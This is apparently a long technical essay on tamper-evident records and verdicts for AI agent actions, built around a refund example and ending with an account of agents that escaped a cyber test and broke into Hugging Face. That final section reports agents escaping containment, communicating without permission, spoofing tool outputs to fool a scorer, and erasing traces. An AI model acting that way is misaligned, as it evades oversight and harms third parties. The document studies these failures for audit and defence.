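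A program called the validator first checks that the three are well formed, for example that no event is its own ancestor. It then checks five invariants. Below, *H* is a hash function, *t*(*e*) is the time the recorder gave event *e*, and *a* ≺ *e* means that *a* is a causal ancestor of *e*. Ver(*e*, *K*) = 1 means that the signature on *e* is valid under key *K*, where *K*<sub>G</sub> is the gateway's key and *K*<sub>R</sub> is the recorder's. Valid(*C*, *t*) = 1 means that *t* falls within the contract's period and that nobody had revoked the contract by then.

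- ***I*<sub>1</sub>, authorized start.** One signed approval under a valid contract stands at the root, and every effect descends from it. There is exactly one root *a* with decision(*a*) = allow, contract(*a*) = *H*(*C*), Ver(*a*, *K*<sub>G</sub>) = 1 and Valid(*C*, *t*(*a*)) = 1, and *a* ≼ *e* for every *e* with an effect.
- ***I*<sub>2</sub>, approval for each effect.** Each effect has its own earlier approval, which covers the capability used. For every *e* with an effect there is exactly one *g* to which *e* refers, with decision(*g*) = allow, contract(*g*) = *H*(*C*), *g* ≺ *e*, scope(*g*)(capability(*e*)) = 1, Ver(*g*, *K*<sub>G</sub>) = 1 and Valid(*C*, *t*(*e*)) = 1.
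- ***I*<sub>3</sub>, no effect after a refusal.** If decision(*d*) = deny, then every descendant *e* of *d* on that branch has effect(*e*) = none and an empty change hash.
- ***I*<sub>4</sub>, unaltered order.** For consecutive events, previous(*e*<sub>i</sub>) = *H*(*e*<sub>i−1</sub>) and Ver(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *K*<sub>R</sub>) = 1. The sequence numbers always rise and agree with the causal order.
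- ***I*<sub>5a</sub>, matching replay context.** For every *e*, envelope(*e*) = *H*(*R*<sub>e</sub>), where *R*<sub>e</sub> is the part of *R* needed to replay *e*.

The validator returns PoE(*C*, *T*, *R*) = 1 only if the well-formedness check passes and all five invariants hold. The system may then issue a signed certificate, which can serve as permission for the next step in a workflow.

### Who may hold the key

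The five invariants apply to events in *T*, and the script's refund is not in *T*. Rhodes and Kang deal with this by dividing the system so that no component both decides and acts. Four of its parts matter for the refund:

1. The planner, which contains the language model, proposes an $80 refund for order 4417. The others do not trust it.
2. The gateway compares the proposal with the contract and signs an approval or a refusal.
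3. The effector, the only component with the provider's key, sends an event to the recorder and waits.
4. The recorder seals the event in the stream and returns a signed acknowledgment. Only then does the effector send the refund to the provider.

Their lemma states that every lasting change within the declared boundary has an event in *T*, sealed before the change takes effect, if four conditions hold: (1) changes within the boundary require the effector's credentials, (2) the effector always obtains the recorder's acknowledgment before acting, (3) no other credentials can make such changes, and (4) nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key. Conditions 1 and 3 ensure that every change passes through the effector. Condition 2 ensures that the effector has an acknowledgment before it acts, and condition 4 ensures that the acknowledgment is genuine.

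With this arrangement, the settings file would have contained no key, and the script would have failed. But the conditions are hard to meet. A support worker who makes refunds from the provider's dashboard holds a second credential, so the shop has to either send her refunds through the effector too or limit the boundary to the agent's account. The proof also assumes that the effector describes the change correctly. A faulty effector could have an $80 refund sealed and then send $800, and every condition as printed would still hold.

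The lemma guarantees an event for every effect, but some events may have no effect, because the provider can reject the refund after the recorder has sealed the event. Since the recorder seals this event before the provider answers, it can describe only the planned change. A later event may record the provider's answer, but the lemma doesn't require one.

### Completeness in the soundness bound

Rhodes and Kang then ask how likely an attacker is to get an execution past the validator although it breaks one of the guarantees, such as "no effect without approval". Slightly abbreviated, their bound on that probability is:

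Adv ≤ *q*<sub>G</sub> · Adv<sub>gateway signature</sub> + *q*<sub>R</sub> · Adv<sub>recorder signature</sub> + *q*<sub>H</sub>² · Adv<sub>hash</sub> + ε<sub>tc</sub> + ε<sub>dep</sub> + ε<sub>clock</sub>

The first three terms cover forged signatures and hash collisions, and each *q* counts the opportunities for one. With sound cryptography and long enough keys, these terms are close to zero. The other three cover deployment failures: an effect without a record (ε<sub>tc</sub>), an undeclared input that affected the run (ε<sub>dep</sub>), and a recorder clock that runs backward (ε<sub>clock</sub>).

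Completeness has to be a deployment term because the validator's only inputs are the triple, the registry of contracts and the revocation list. A refund made with a leaked key changes none of these, so the validator returns the same answer whether or not the refund happened. Longer signing keys do not reduce the chance that somebody has left a provider key in a settings file. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the bound cannot be lower than 0.001. Rhodes and Kang give no value for ε<sub>tc</sub>, and they do not claim that the system is more reliable than its credential management. They also assume that the gateway and the recorder are uncompromised, so the bound contains no term for a corrupt recorder that still holds its key.

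They concede that once the assumptions are in place, the proof essentially adds up the ways to fail. The list of failures is the useful part for an operator, because it shows which ones cryptography covers and which ones somebody has to look for.

### A prototype on one computer

The published measurements are preliminary and come from the company's own authors. The authors compared direct tool calls with calls through their prototype on one desktop machine, running 1,000 trials for each figure.

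| Workload | Direct | With the prototype | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five-step pipeline | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| Batch of 50 in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The added time is about 2.7 ms whether the test runs a single action or the whole batch, so the percentage falls mainly because the batch takes longer to run. That delay would hardly matter for a refund request that has to go to a payment provider and back. The gateway's decision takes 1.1 ms of the added time, and would take longer with more rules.

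A standard run of eight events takes 1.1 KB after compression. That figure excludes the saved inputs needed for replay, such as tool responses and retrieved documents. Rhodes and Kang estimate that these inputs could add 10 to 100 times as much for an agent with a long context.

The prototype also rejected all the manipulated traces in two sets of 10,000 trials, and it rejected no unaltered ones. The manipulations were replaced, reordered or deleted events in one set and writes that bypassed the gateway in the other. But the validator examines only the trace, so it could detect those writes only because they appeared there without a valid approval. The trials did not include a write that left no event, which is the case the lemma is about. Rhodes and Kang leave more realistic attacks to a later paper.

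### Did the customer get what she was owed?

None of the five invariants compares the effect with the outcome the user wanted. *I*<sub>1</sub> and *I*<sub>2</sub> compare it with the authorization, *I*<sub>3</sub> checks for effects after a refusal, and the last two check the history and the replay data. The contract lists no postcondition. If the agent refunds $8 instead of $80, or pays the customer of order 4418 by mistake, the validator accepts the refund because it is below $100.

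A shop could write a narrower contract that allows only an $80 refund on order 4417. This would stop both mistakes, because they are visible in the request. The contract would not catch a provider that answers "refund issued" but makes no refund. Replaying the execution would not help either, because replay uses the saved response, so the agent would reach the same false conclusion.

Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that an execution can stay within its contract, and so be valid, even when the contract is bad or the authorized action is unwise. They claim to prove authorization, path and history, and the invariants match that claim.

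### A protected recorder

The bound assumes an honest recorder. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can change the recorder's program while it runs, and the altered program still has the signing key. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature shows which key signed a record but not what software was using that key.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and closed to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor can also hash the program's code, which is called measuring it, and sign the result. In the IETF's terms, the machine is the attester, the signed measurement is the evidence, and the auditor is the relying party. The verifier compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved recorder. A match shows that the approved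 program was running, but this is only reassuring if somebody has examined that program.

The attestation also has to belong to the right record, because otherwise the shop could attach a genuine one to a false record. Sokolov hashes the recorded outcome together with a fresh random number from the verifier, and the security chip signs this along with its measurements. In four trial cases, the checks accepted a correct platform, noticed a changed model measurement, and rejected both an old attestation and a forged outcome. The chip was a software emulator and the model measurement a stand-in value, so the trial shows that the protocol works but not how secure real hardware would be. (Sokolov also combines such results with a check of authorization, which belongs with the discussion of verdicts.)

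An attestation describes the program at one moment, so a measurement from 09:00 is weaker evidence about a refund at 14:02 than one taken at the time of the refund. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established, but attestation during operation as still largely undefined.

### TRACE

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would govern TRACE, a specification for hardware-attested records of AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. The announcement mentions nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that figure doesn't measure how many organizations use TRACE.

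*TRACE v0.1*, the project's description, gives a sample record for a payments agent. The record names the agent and its model, and includes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the type of processor and the measurement of the protected program. It also contains a hash of the policy, a field for whether it was enforced, the sensitivity of the data, details of how the software was built, and the verifier's appraisal. The record lists the tool calls as one hash and a count of three, and doesn't show what they changed.

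AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* documents the open-source gateway that produces these records. The gateway runs a policy check inside the protected environment, adds each call and decision to a hash chain, and signs a claim at the end of the session. The newer version of the record also lists each call's tool, data class and decision. An auditor should check whether the gateway ran in "silent" mode, where it neither blocks nor logs anything, or in software mode, where the claim is signed but not backed by hardware.

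The agent has to send its calls to this gateway instead of directly to the tools. Hardware protection makes the gateway's log harder to falsify, but a script with its own key still bypasses the gateway. The documentation lists an experimental sandbox meant to confine the agent. Until such a sandbox is reliable, the shop also needs Rhodes and Kang's rule that the provider's key should exist only inside the gateway.

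According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OPAQUE's chief executive said that general adoption of TRACE would make it possible to control what AI models and agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". Siddique (2026), who also works for OPAQUE, is more careful in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. He writes that a claim covers which tools the agent called through the gateway, the policy decision on each call, and which policy was loaded. He leaves the tool server's own response to future work.

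Siddique also notes that the protection assumes the attacker has no physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a particular problem when the auditor distrusts the operator and the server is in the operator's own office. Renting the machine from a cloud company reduces the problem if the auditor trusts that company not to help the operator with such an attack.

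### Proof without trusting the host

An agent's host is whoever runs the machine it works on. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, assume that the host is malicious and may swap the model, change its inputs or invent its outputs. Their system starts from an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's components and the kind of proof required for each. Anyone with the document can check an output against the declared configuration.

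For calls to outside services that involve a secret, such as a private key for a model provider, they favor Web Proofs, which are notarized transcripts of an encrypted web connection. The host cannot later change what the service sent, and the proof can hide the secret from the person checking it. The service does not have to change anything. A call with such a proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. For public data such as prices, a relay inside a trusted execution environment is faster. Grigor and colleagues used both methods in a trading agent that supplies a proof for each decision.

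The shop might best use a Web Proof for the read-back. A proof of the provider's answer at 14:03 would let an auditor confirm that the provider reported one $80 refund, even if she doesn't trust the shop's server or its log.

Web Proofs do not make the record complete, though. Grigor and colleagues state that the host may suppress or delay outputs, and that their guarantees cover only results that someone eventually receives. The shop could present 420 proven refunds and omit one more, so the auditor needs the provider's own list to find it.

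### Genuine software, wrong response

Grigor and colleagues also assume that every outside service behaves as specified. Suppose the shop has adopted everything above, but a fault in the provider's server makes it return "refund issued" without booking anything. The customer does not get her $80, even though the effector holds the only key, the recorder seals the event first, the hardware correctly confirms that the approved software ran, and a Web Proof correctly confirms that the response came from the provider.

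Reading back the refund table can still uncover the fault. The shop should send this query through the same gateway, so that the record contains both the provider's "refund issued" at 14:02 and evidence that the table was still empty long after any refund should have appeared.

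## What should a verdict say, and what should follow from it?

In the case of the faulty provider, the record verdict on the refund is favorable and the outcome verdict is not. *EP Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft on evidence for agents' actions, treats a valid signature and an observed effect as different facts. A single green "verified" would hide that difference. For order 4417, the two verdicts can combine in these ways:

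| Record | Outcome | What an auditor may conclude | What a running agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Met | The shop's account is unaltered, and the refund and notice existed when the checker looked | The task is done |
| Authentic | Unmet | The shop really did record "refund issued", but the refund wasn't there | The task is not done, and the customer shouldn't hear that it is |
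| Unverifiable | Met | The refund exists, but the record can't show who requested it or under which rule | No second refund is needed, and somebody should look into the record |
| Unverifiable | Unknown | Nothing yet, so the next step is to ask the provider | Neither success nor failure, so it should read again or ask for help |

The auditor needs both verdicts, but the agent's next step depends mostly on the outcome. In the third row, an agent that mistook a problem with the record for a failed refund would refund the customer twice.

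### Why two values are too few

A verifier that can only pass or fail a record has to do one or the other even when it can't complete its checks. Msebenzi's verifier for hash chains therefore has three verdicts. VALID means every check passed. INVALID means the verifier obtained the key and the record failed against it, for example because the signature didn't match. UNVERIFIABLE means the verifier couldn't determine whether the record was valid, for example because it couldn't reach the key.

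Programs must treat both INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE as failures, but Msebenzi forbids merging them. Someone who sees only "failed" cannot tell whether the record was rewritten, which calls for an investigation, or a key was unreachable, which may only require trying again later.

The prescribed order of checks blurs this distinction. The verifier checks the fingerprint of the request before the signature and stops at the first failure. If an employee replaces the hash of a refund's arguments, the fingerprint no longer matches and the verdict is UNVERIFIABLE, the same as for an unreachable key. Msebenzi lets verifiers report a more detailed result alongside the verdict, and his own program has a separate "tampered" result. An operator should keep that detail, because the three verdicts alone can hide an altered record.

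*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) checks an agent's work and returns PASS, FAIL or INDETERMINATE, along with evidence about what went wrong. The check uses tests and direct inspection of the environment where possible, and otherwise an evaluator separate from the agent. The agent starts with limited tools, context and permissions, and the system expands them only when the work does not pass.

INDETERMINATE is useful as a third verdict only if the system responds to it differently from the other two, but in Babu's printed algorithm it leads to the same step as FAIL. The system looks for what the agent lacked, then either expands it and reruns the task or stops. Rerunning a calculation is harmless, but rerunning a refund request that timed out could issue the refund twice.

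Sokolov, who tied records to measurements of the machine that produced them, uses two sets of three values:

| Question | Yes | No | No current answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record authentic? (Msebenzi) | VALID | INVALID | UNVERIFIABLE |
| Did the task succeed? (Babu) | PASS | FAIL | INDETERMINATE |
| Was the action authorized? (Sokolov) | Authorised | Unauthorised | Indeterminate |
| Was the platform as claimed? (Sokolov) | Attested | Contested | Expired |

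Sokolov combines his two questions into nine possible verdicts. He considers "Authorised, Contested" the most interesting failure, where the log shows a properly approved refund but the hardware measurement doesn't match the approved software, which casts doubt on the log. His trial covered only the three verdicts that begin with "Authorised", since checking authorization requires no hardware.

Even a verdict of "Authorised, Attested" does not show whether the customer has her $80. The platform values also have no category for a machine that supplied no usable evidence, because "Expired" covers only evidence or supporting material that is out of date.

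*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* suggests a more exact way to define "unknown". Its system keeps a set *B* of all the states the outside system could be in, given what the agent has observed so far. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every one of those states. Extending this to all three outcome verdicts for a postcondition *C* gives:

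- **Met:** *C*(*s*) = 1 for every state *s* in *B*.
- **Unmet:** *C*(*s*) = 0 for every state *s* in *B*.
- **Unknown:** *C*(*s*) = 1 for some states in *B* and 0 for others.

The certificate also requires that the goal still hold after any pending effects occur. If the table shows one $80 refund but the provider may still be processing an earlier request, the postcondition is true now but could be false a minute later, so the system would not certify the refund yet.

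### What a verdict should name

A verdict should name the claim, the evidence, the checker, the time and what nobody checked. For order 4417, it might read:

"At 14:03, version 2 of the shop's checker queried the provider's live table and found exactly one refund for order 4417, for $80. The mail service's outbox contained exactly one notice to the customer. The checker did not look for refunds on other orders, and nobody has confirmed that the money reached the customer's account."

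The last sentence is easy to leave out, but without it a reader might think the verdict covers more than it does. A record verdict needs the same details, plus the public key and its source.

### Six responses

An agent or its operator can respond to a verdict in six ways:

- **Continue** if the postcondition is met and nothing still pending could change that.
- **Wait and read again** if the outcome is unknown and a later reading could settle it.
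- **Retry** if the action is still needed and repeating it would be safe in every state that remains possible.
- **Reverse or compensate** if the action had an unwanted effect and the agent has permission to repair it.
- **Hand the task to a person** if the next step needs information or authority that the agent lacks.
- **Stop** if no safe step remains, and report the outcome as unmet or unknown.

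Knowing that a refund is missing isn't enough to make a retry safe. Suppose the reply to the refund request gets lost, and a reliable query one second later finds no refund. Either the request never arrived, or the provider has accepted it but not yet booked the refund. The postcondition is false in both cases, but a retry is safe only in the first.

A working idempotency key makes the retry safe in both cases. Without one, the shop needs to know the longest an accepted request can take. If the provider guarantees to book accepted requests within 60 seconds, the agent can wait that long and query again. If there is still no refund, the request never arrived and the agent can send it again. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* applies this rule strictly, rejecting any action that would cause a new violation in any state that is still possible, however unlikely.

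When a person takes over a failed task, the paper recommends telling them which requests were already made, their known effects, what remains uncertain, what still has to happen, which next steps are allowed, and how much time and money has been spent. A handoff does not count as completing the task, because the person may answer too late.

The same paper tested how well language models choose between such responses. In its simulated tasks, two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-flash, received the available evidence and proposed one action at a time. A program blocked unsafe proposals. With the evidence alone, the models reached a certified completion in 9 of 58 cases, compared with 30 of 58 when a planning program also recommended the next action.

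In a separate comparison without language models, the planner and a fixed set of rules each certified 28 of 37 cases. Operators may therefore be able to let fairly simple code choose the response. But the programs in these tests had a list of every possible outcome of each request, which a real provider does not supply. Larger models might also need less help.

### Compensating for what cannot be undone

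Compensation means taking a second action to make up for the first. The idea comes from the saga, a database pattern from 1987 that splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car. To cancel the trip, the agent needs a cancellation tool for each booking and the confirmation numbers from the original calls.

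The system logs every tool call. When a call fails, the system first retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others. As printed, the procedure doesn't check the outside system before retrying, so it should not handle a timed-out refund that lacks an idempotency key.

Some effects cannot be undone. If the customer receives two notices about her refund, the shop can apologize, but the apology is a third message, and deleting the shop's record of the duplicate changes nothing for her. The requirement of exactly one notice remains unmet, so the verdict should be "unmet, compensated" instead of "met". If the notice went out but the refund failed, the shop can sometimes make the notice true by completing the refund, which is better than sending a correction.

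*Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much. For example, the shop might have to pay a debt collector $50 to recover $5 it overpaid.

It is safer to identify such actions before the agent takes them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classes actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. Perera and colleagues make the riskier assumption that a tool has no side effects if their system finds no compensating tool for it. An email tool usually has no matching "unsend" tool, so the system could treat a delivered message as harmless. They acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification.

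Compensation needs its own permission and its own check. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats it as a separately authorized operation. If the shop refunds $80 twice, for instance, getting the second $80 back may mean charging the customer's card, which permission to issue refunds does not cover. The charge can also time out, leaving the shop with a second unknown outcome, so the shop should check whether the charge went through before recording the overpayment as corrected.

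*POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, STRATUS, that gives a transaction a verdict of either "commit" or "abort" and reverses a stack of completed actions if the verdict is "abort". A refund with an unknown outcome would have to get one of these two verdicts, but "commit" could leave the customer without her money, and "abort" could trigger a reversal of a refund that never happened.

Experiments by Perera and colleagues show that compensation is still unreliable. In one task, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their system succeeded in two of three runs, an agent that planned ahead succeeded in one, and two ordinary agents failed in all three. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four approaches failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the approaches.

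Unnecessary compensation can also do damage. In another task, with broken machines, the agent that planned ahead made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations when it had no limit on planning rounds. Perera and colleagues had to modify that system because its published code failed, so the original might behave differently. Limiting the number of compensations would still be sensible in any such system.

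### What false alarms cost

Suppose 6% of 1,000 actions don't meet their postconditions, which is about the rate of false success in the customer-service runs described earlier. Suppose also that the checker is right 95% of the time, whether or not the postcondition is met.

| | Checker raises an alarm | Checker raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 actions with an unmet postcondition | 57 | 3 |
| 940 actions with a met postcondition | 47 | 893 |

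The checker raises 104 alarms, of which only 57 (55%) are correct. Because successful actions far outnumber failed ones, even a small error rate on the successful ones produces many false alarms. If only 1% of actions had an unmet postcondition, about 16% of the alarms would be correct. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since 893 of the 896 unflagged actions succeeded.

The harm from the 47 false alarms depends on how the shop responds. If it automatically repeats every flagged $80 refund without an idempotency key, it pays out an extra $3,760. If a person spends five minutes on each of the 104 alarms, the work takes 8 hours and 40 minutes. A second query for each alarm takes almost no effort. If its errors were independent of the first query's errors, about 54 true alarms and 2 false ones would remain.

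However, the errors are often related. If the first query read an outdated copy of the refund table, a second query a moment later may read the same copy. Waiting longer before the second query, or sending it to the main copy, would help more. Answering "unknown" until the usual delay has passed would also avoid some false alarms.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right, *L* the cost of leaving a missing effect unrepaired, and *D* the cost of an unnecessary repeat. Repeating the action is better than doing nothing if:

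*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

With 57 true alarms and 47 false ones, repeating the action does less harm on average than not repeating it if the harm from a duplicate (*D*) is less than about 1.2 times the harm from a missing action (*L*). A shop might reasonably resend a notice at those odds, since a duplicate is probably a smaller nuisance than no notice. It should query again before repeating an $80 refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* would not allow either repeat while a harmful duplicate remained possible, which prevents duplicates but leaves some customers waiting.

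### Should a verdict decide whether the next action may start?

Msebenzi says that a record's presence, absence or verdict must not influence a gate that decides whether an action may start. In Rhodes and Kang's *Proof of Execution*, by contrast, the scheduler uses the certificate for a valid execution to authorize the next action. Errors lead to a retry or are referred to a person, and suspicious patterns lead to a review.

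Msebenzi's reason is mainly structural. The gate decides first and the recorder documents what follows, so a record should not be able to override or reorder the gate's decisions. There are also practical reasons for his rule. A record can be authentic but false, so a gate that opens for every VALID record would open even if the record reported a refund that never happened. If the key server went down, good records would become UNVERIFIABLE, which could stop every agent in the shop. And if favorable records unlocked further work, whoever produced the records would have a reason to make them look favorable.

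Msebenzi lets the operator decide whether to stop an agent when recording fails, for example by withholding a tool's result until a record exists. He requires only that the system report the failure.

One argument for Rhodes and Kang's approach is that a bad step can damage the steps that follow. If an agent changed a price list without approval, the shop should find out before the agent sends the new prices to 10,000 customers, not in an audit a month later. Their certificate also includes information about the agent's path that the final state does not show. The price list may look normal even though the missing approval makes the execution invalid.

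If the shop later discovers a problem, it can also revoke their certificate so that no further work relies on it, while keeping the record that the execution was valid at the time. Revocation doesn't undo work that has already started, so *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who finds a bad record can then list the effects that need compensation.

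The certificate does not cover the postcondition, so the scheduler may release the notice even if the provider never booked the refund. The gate for the notice should therefore also require a positive outcome verdict.

Msebenzi's rule allows such a requirement. His draft works alongside a separate family of checks that read the state of the world before an action and stop it if a condition is false. Before the agent sends the notice, one of these checks could query the refund table, so the result would depend on the earlier action's effect rather than its record.

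A third Internet-Draft, *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), takes a middle position. Under the draft, evidence can fill a named role in a decision but cannot authorize an action by itself, and the program that executes the action makes the final decision. The shop could accept a certificate as evidence that someone approved the refund, but still require a fresh query and apply its usual limits before sending the notice.

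The disagreement remains for facts that a later query can't check. A query can show that the refund exists, but not whether the agent had approval at the time. If the next step depends on that approval, the gate has to rely on a record, and Msebenzi's rule would prevent it from using his record. The fresh query is probably enough for an ordinary refund notice, but the shop has good reason to demand the certificate as well for a large transfer that is legitimate only if two people approved the previous step.

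## What have incidents and laws demanded of these records?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were OpenAI's, and they had escaped from an environment where it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's investigators didn't know whose agents they were, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had been there, whereas an auditor of order 4417 knows from the start which shop and which agent to ask about.

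Four groups have since published accounts, each based on different records: the two companies, a team led by METR (a research organization that evaluates AI models), and a group of outside researchers.

| Who | Records | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and some of the agents' logs from a cloud server they had taken over | The agents' owner, number and reasoning |
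| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and messages, and its own security alerts | Hugging Face's internal logs |
| METR's team | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Outside researchers | Traces the agents left in public | Both companies' private logs |

### Were there 17,600 actions?

Hugging Face was "able to recover" about 17,600 actions that the attackers took from July 9 to July 13, according to its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company retrieved only "some of the agent logs" from the server the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform logs. Its animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

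That total counts what the company recovered, not everything the agents did, and nobody has published what share is missing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first announcement, gave a different impression on July 16 when it described an analysis of the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. "Full" may have meant everything the company had at the time. An auditor who reads that a log is full should ask what it was compared with.

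The recovered logs showed commands and their effects but were a weaker guide to the agents' purpose. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to its test. METR's team could read the agents' reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 agents had taken part and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would not have helped them.

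### How long did attribution take?

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to a cyber test whose agents are exchanging messages without permission. The test continues. |
| July 5 | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests on July 7. |
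| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it does not know which model was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

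Attribution therefore came four days after the disclosure, nine days after the first compromise of Hugging Face, and 23 days after the first alert in the table.

OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face because the two companies' records matched, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

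Like the idempotency key for order 4417, the credentials appeared in two parties' records and showed that both records concerned the same event. A signature would not have replaced this comparison, because Hugging Face could have signed and chained every line of its platform logs and still not known whose agents had produced them.

OpenAI had the more informative records. Reading the right agent transcripts would have revealed the attack, but OpenAI had not connected the transcripts with Hugging Face when the attack became public. Most of the four days were therefore a delay in reading and comparing existing records.

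### What did the transcripts leave out?

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13.

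This is a practical way to measure coverage, because it checks one record against another. With only 100 messages, the true share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower. The method also misses any action that left no message on the board.

Some gaps had technical causes. When an agent's container (its isolated workspace) was reset, the latest part of its transcript disappeared. The transcripts also had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team reconstructed the missing times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

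The agents also falsified some entries. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another. Automated searches found clear cases in 96 transcripts, about 7%, and missed at least one more. All were small tests, such as a call that should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found no larger deception, but acknowledge that the transcripts might not reveal a more sophisticated one.

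OpenAI's report says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these histories affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the other report, which says that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed a log entry after the system wrote it. The log would then have accurately recorded what the tool returned, even though that output was false. A hash chain over the transcripts would have passed verification, just as it does when a provider returns "refund issued" without paying.

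Agents may also have deleted messages. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to systems connected with it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone had altered the board much, but they cannot rule it out. If a witness had stored a fingerprint of the board on July 13, beyond the agents' reach, the fingerprint could have shown whether anything written by then was later changed or deleted.

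#### How independent was the review?

OpenAI supplied all the data, chose the period the review covered, and could redact non-public information. The reviewers spent six days on its premises and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. These terms are fairly generous for a company's live investigation, and the report discloses them in detail, but they make the review less independent than one with direct access to the logs.

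The reviewers' findings also changed as they got access to more transcripts. The first set of about 285 came from a search for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board, and the reviewers say these considerably deepened their understanding.

Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the log reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. They cannot rule out that the model misled them deliberately, though they noticed no case of it. Anyone who relies on a model to read logs needs to check the model's work too.

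Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. By its own estimate, the analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

Public traces were also useful. On September 25, more than two months after the attack, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public information to describe previously unknown behaviors, including agents' attempts to remove traces of their work.

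### A record needs a reader

OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders correctly traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After the second alert, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realize how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. More detailed logs would probably not have changed the decision on June 27, because the responders already had the main facts.

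The time from event to response differed widely between two other cases from 2026. The access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place on June 18, and the notification followed 84 days later, on September 10. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents exceeded their permitted scope during a cyber test, and monitoring led to containment within an hour.

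The two intervals measure slightly different things. One ends at containment and the other at notification, which may come long after somebody has noticed the event, so the 84 days do not show when anyone first read a log. A testing body also expects trouble during a cyber test and has people watching for it. The difference still matters to those affected, because a record can limit the harm if somebody reads it within an hour, but can mostly just help to explain the harm if it leads to a notice after 12 weeks.

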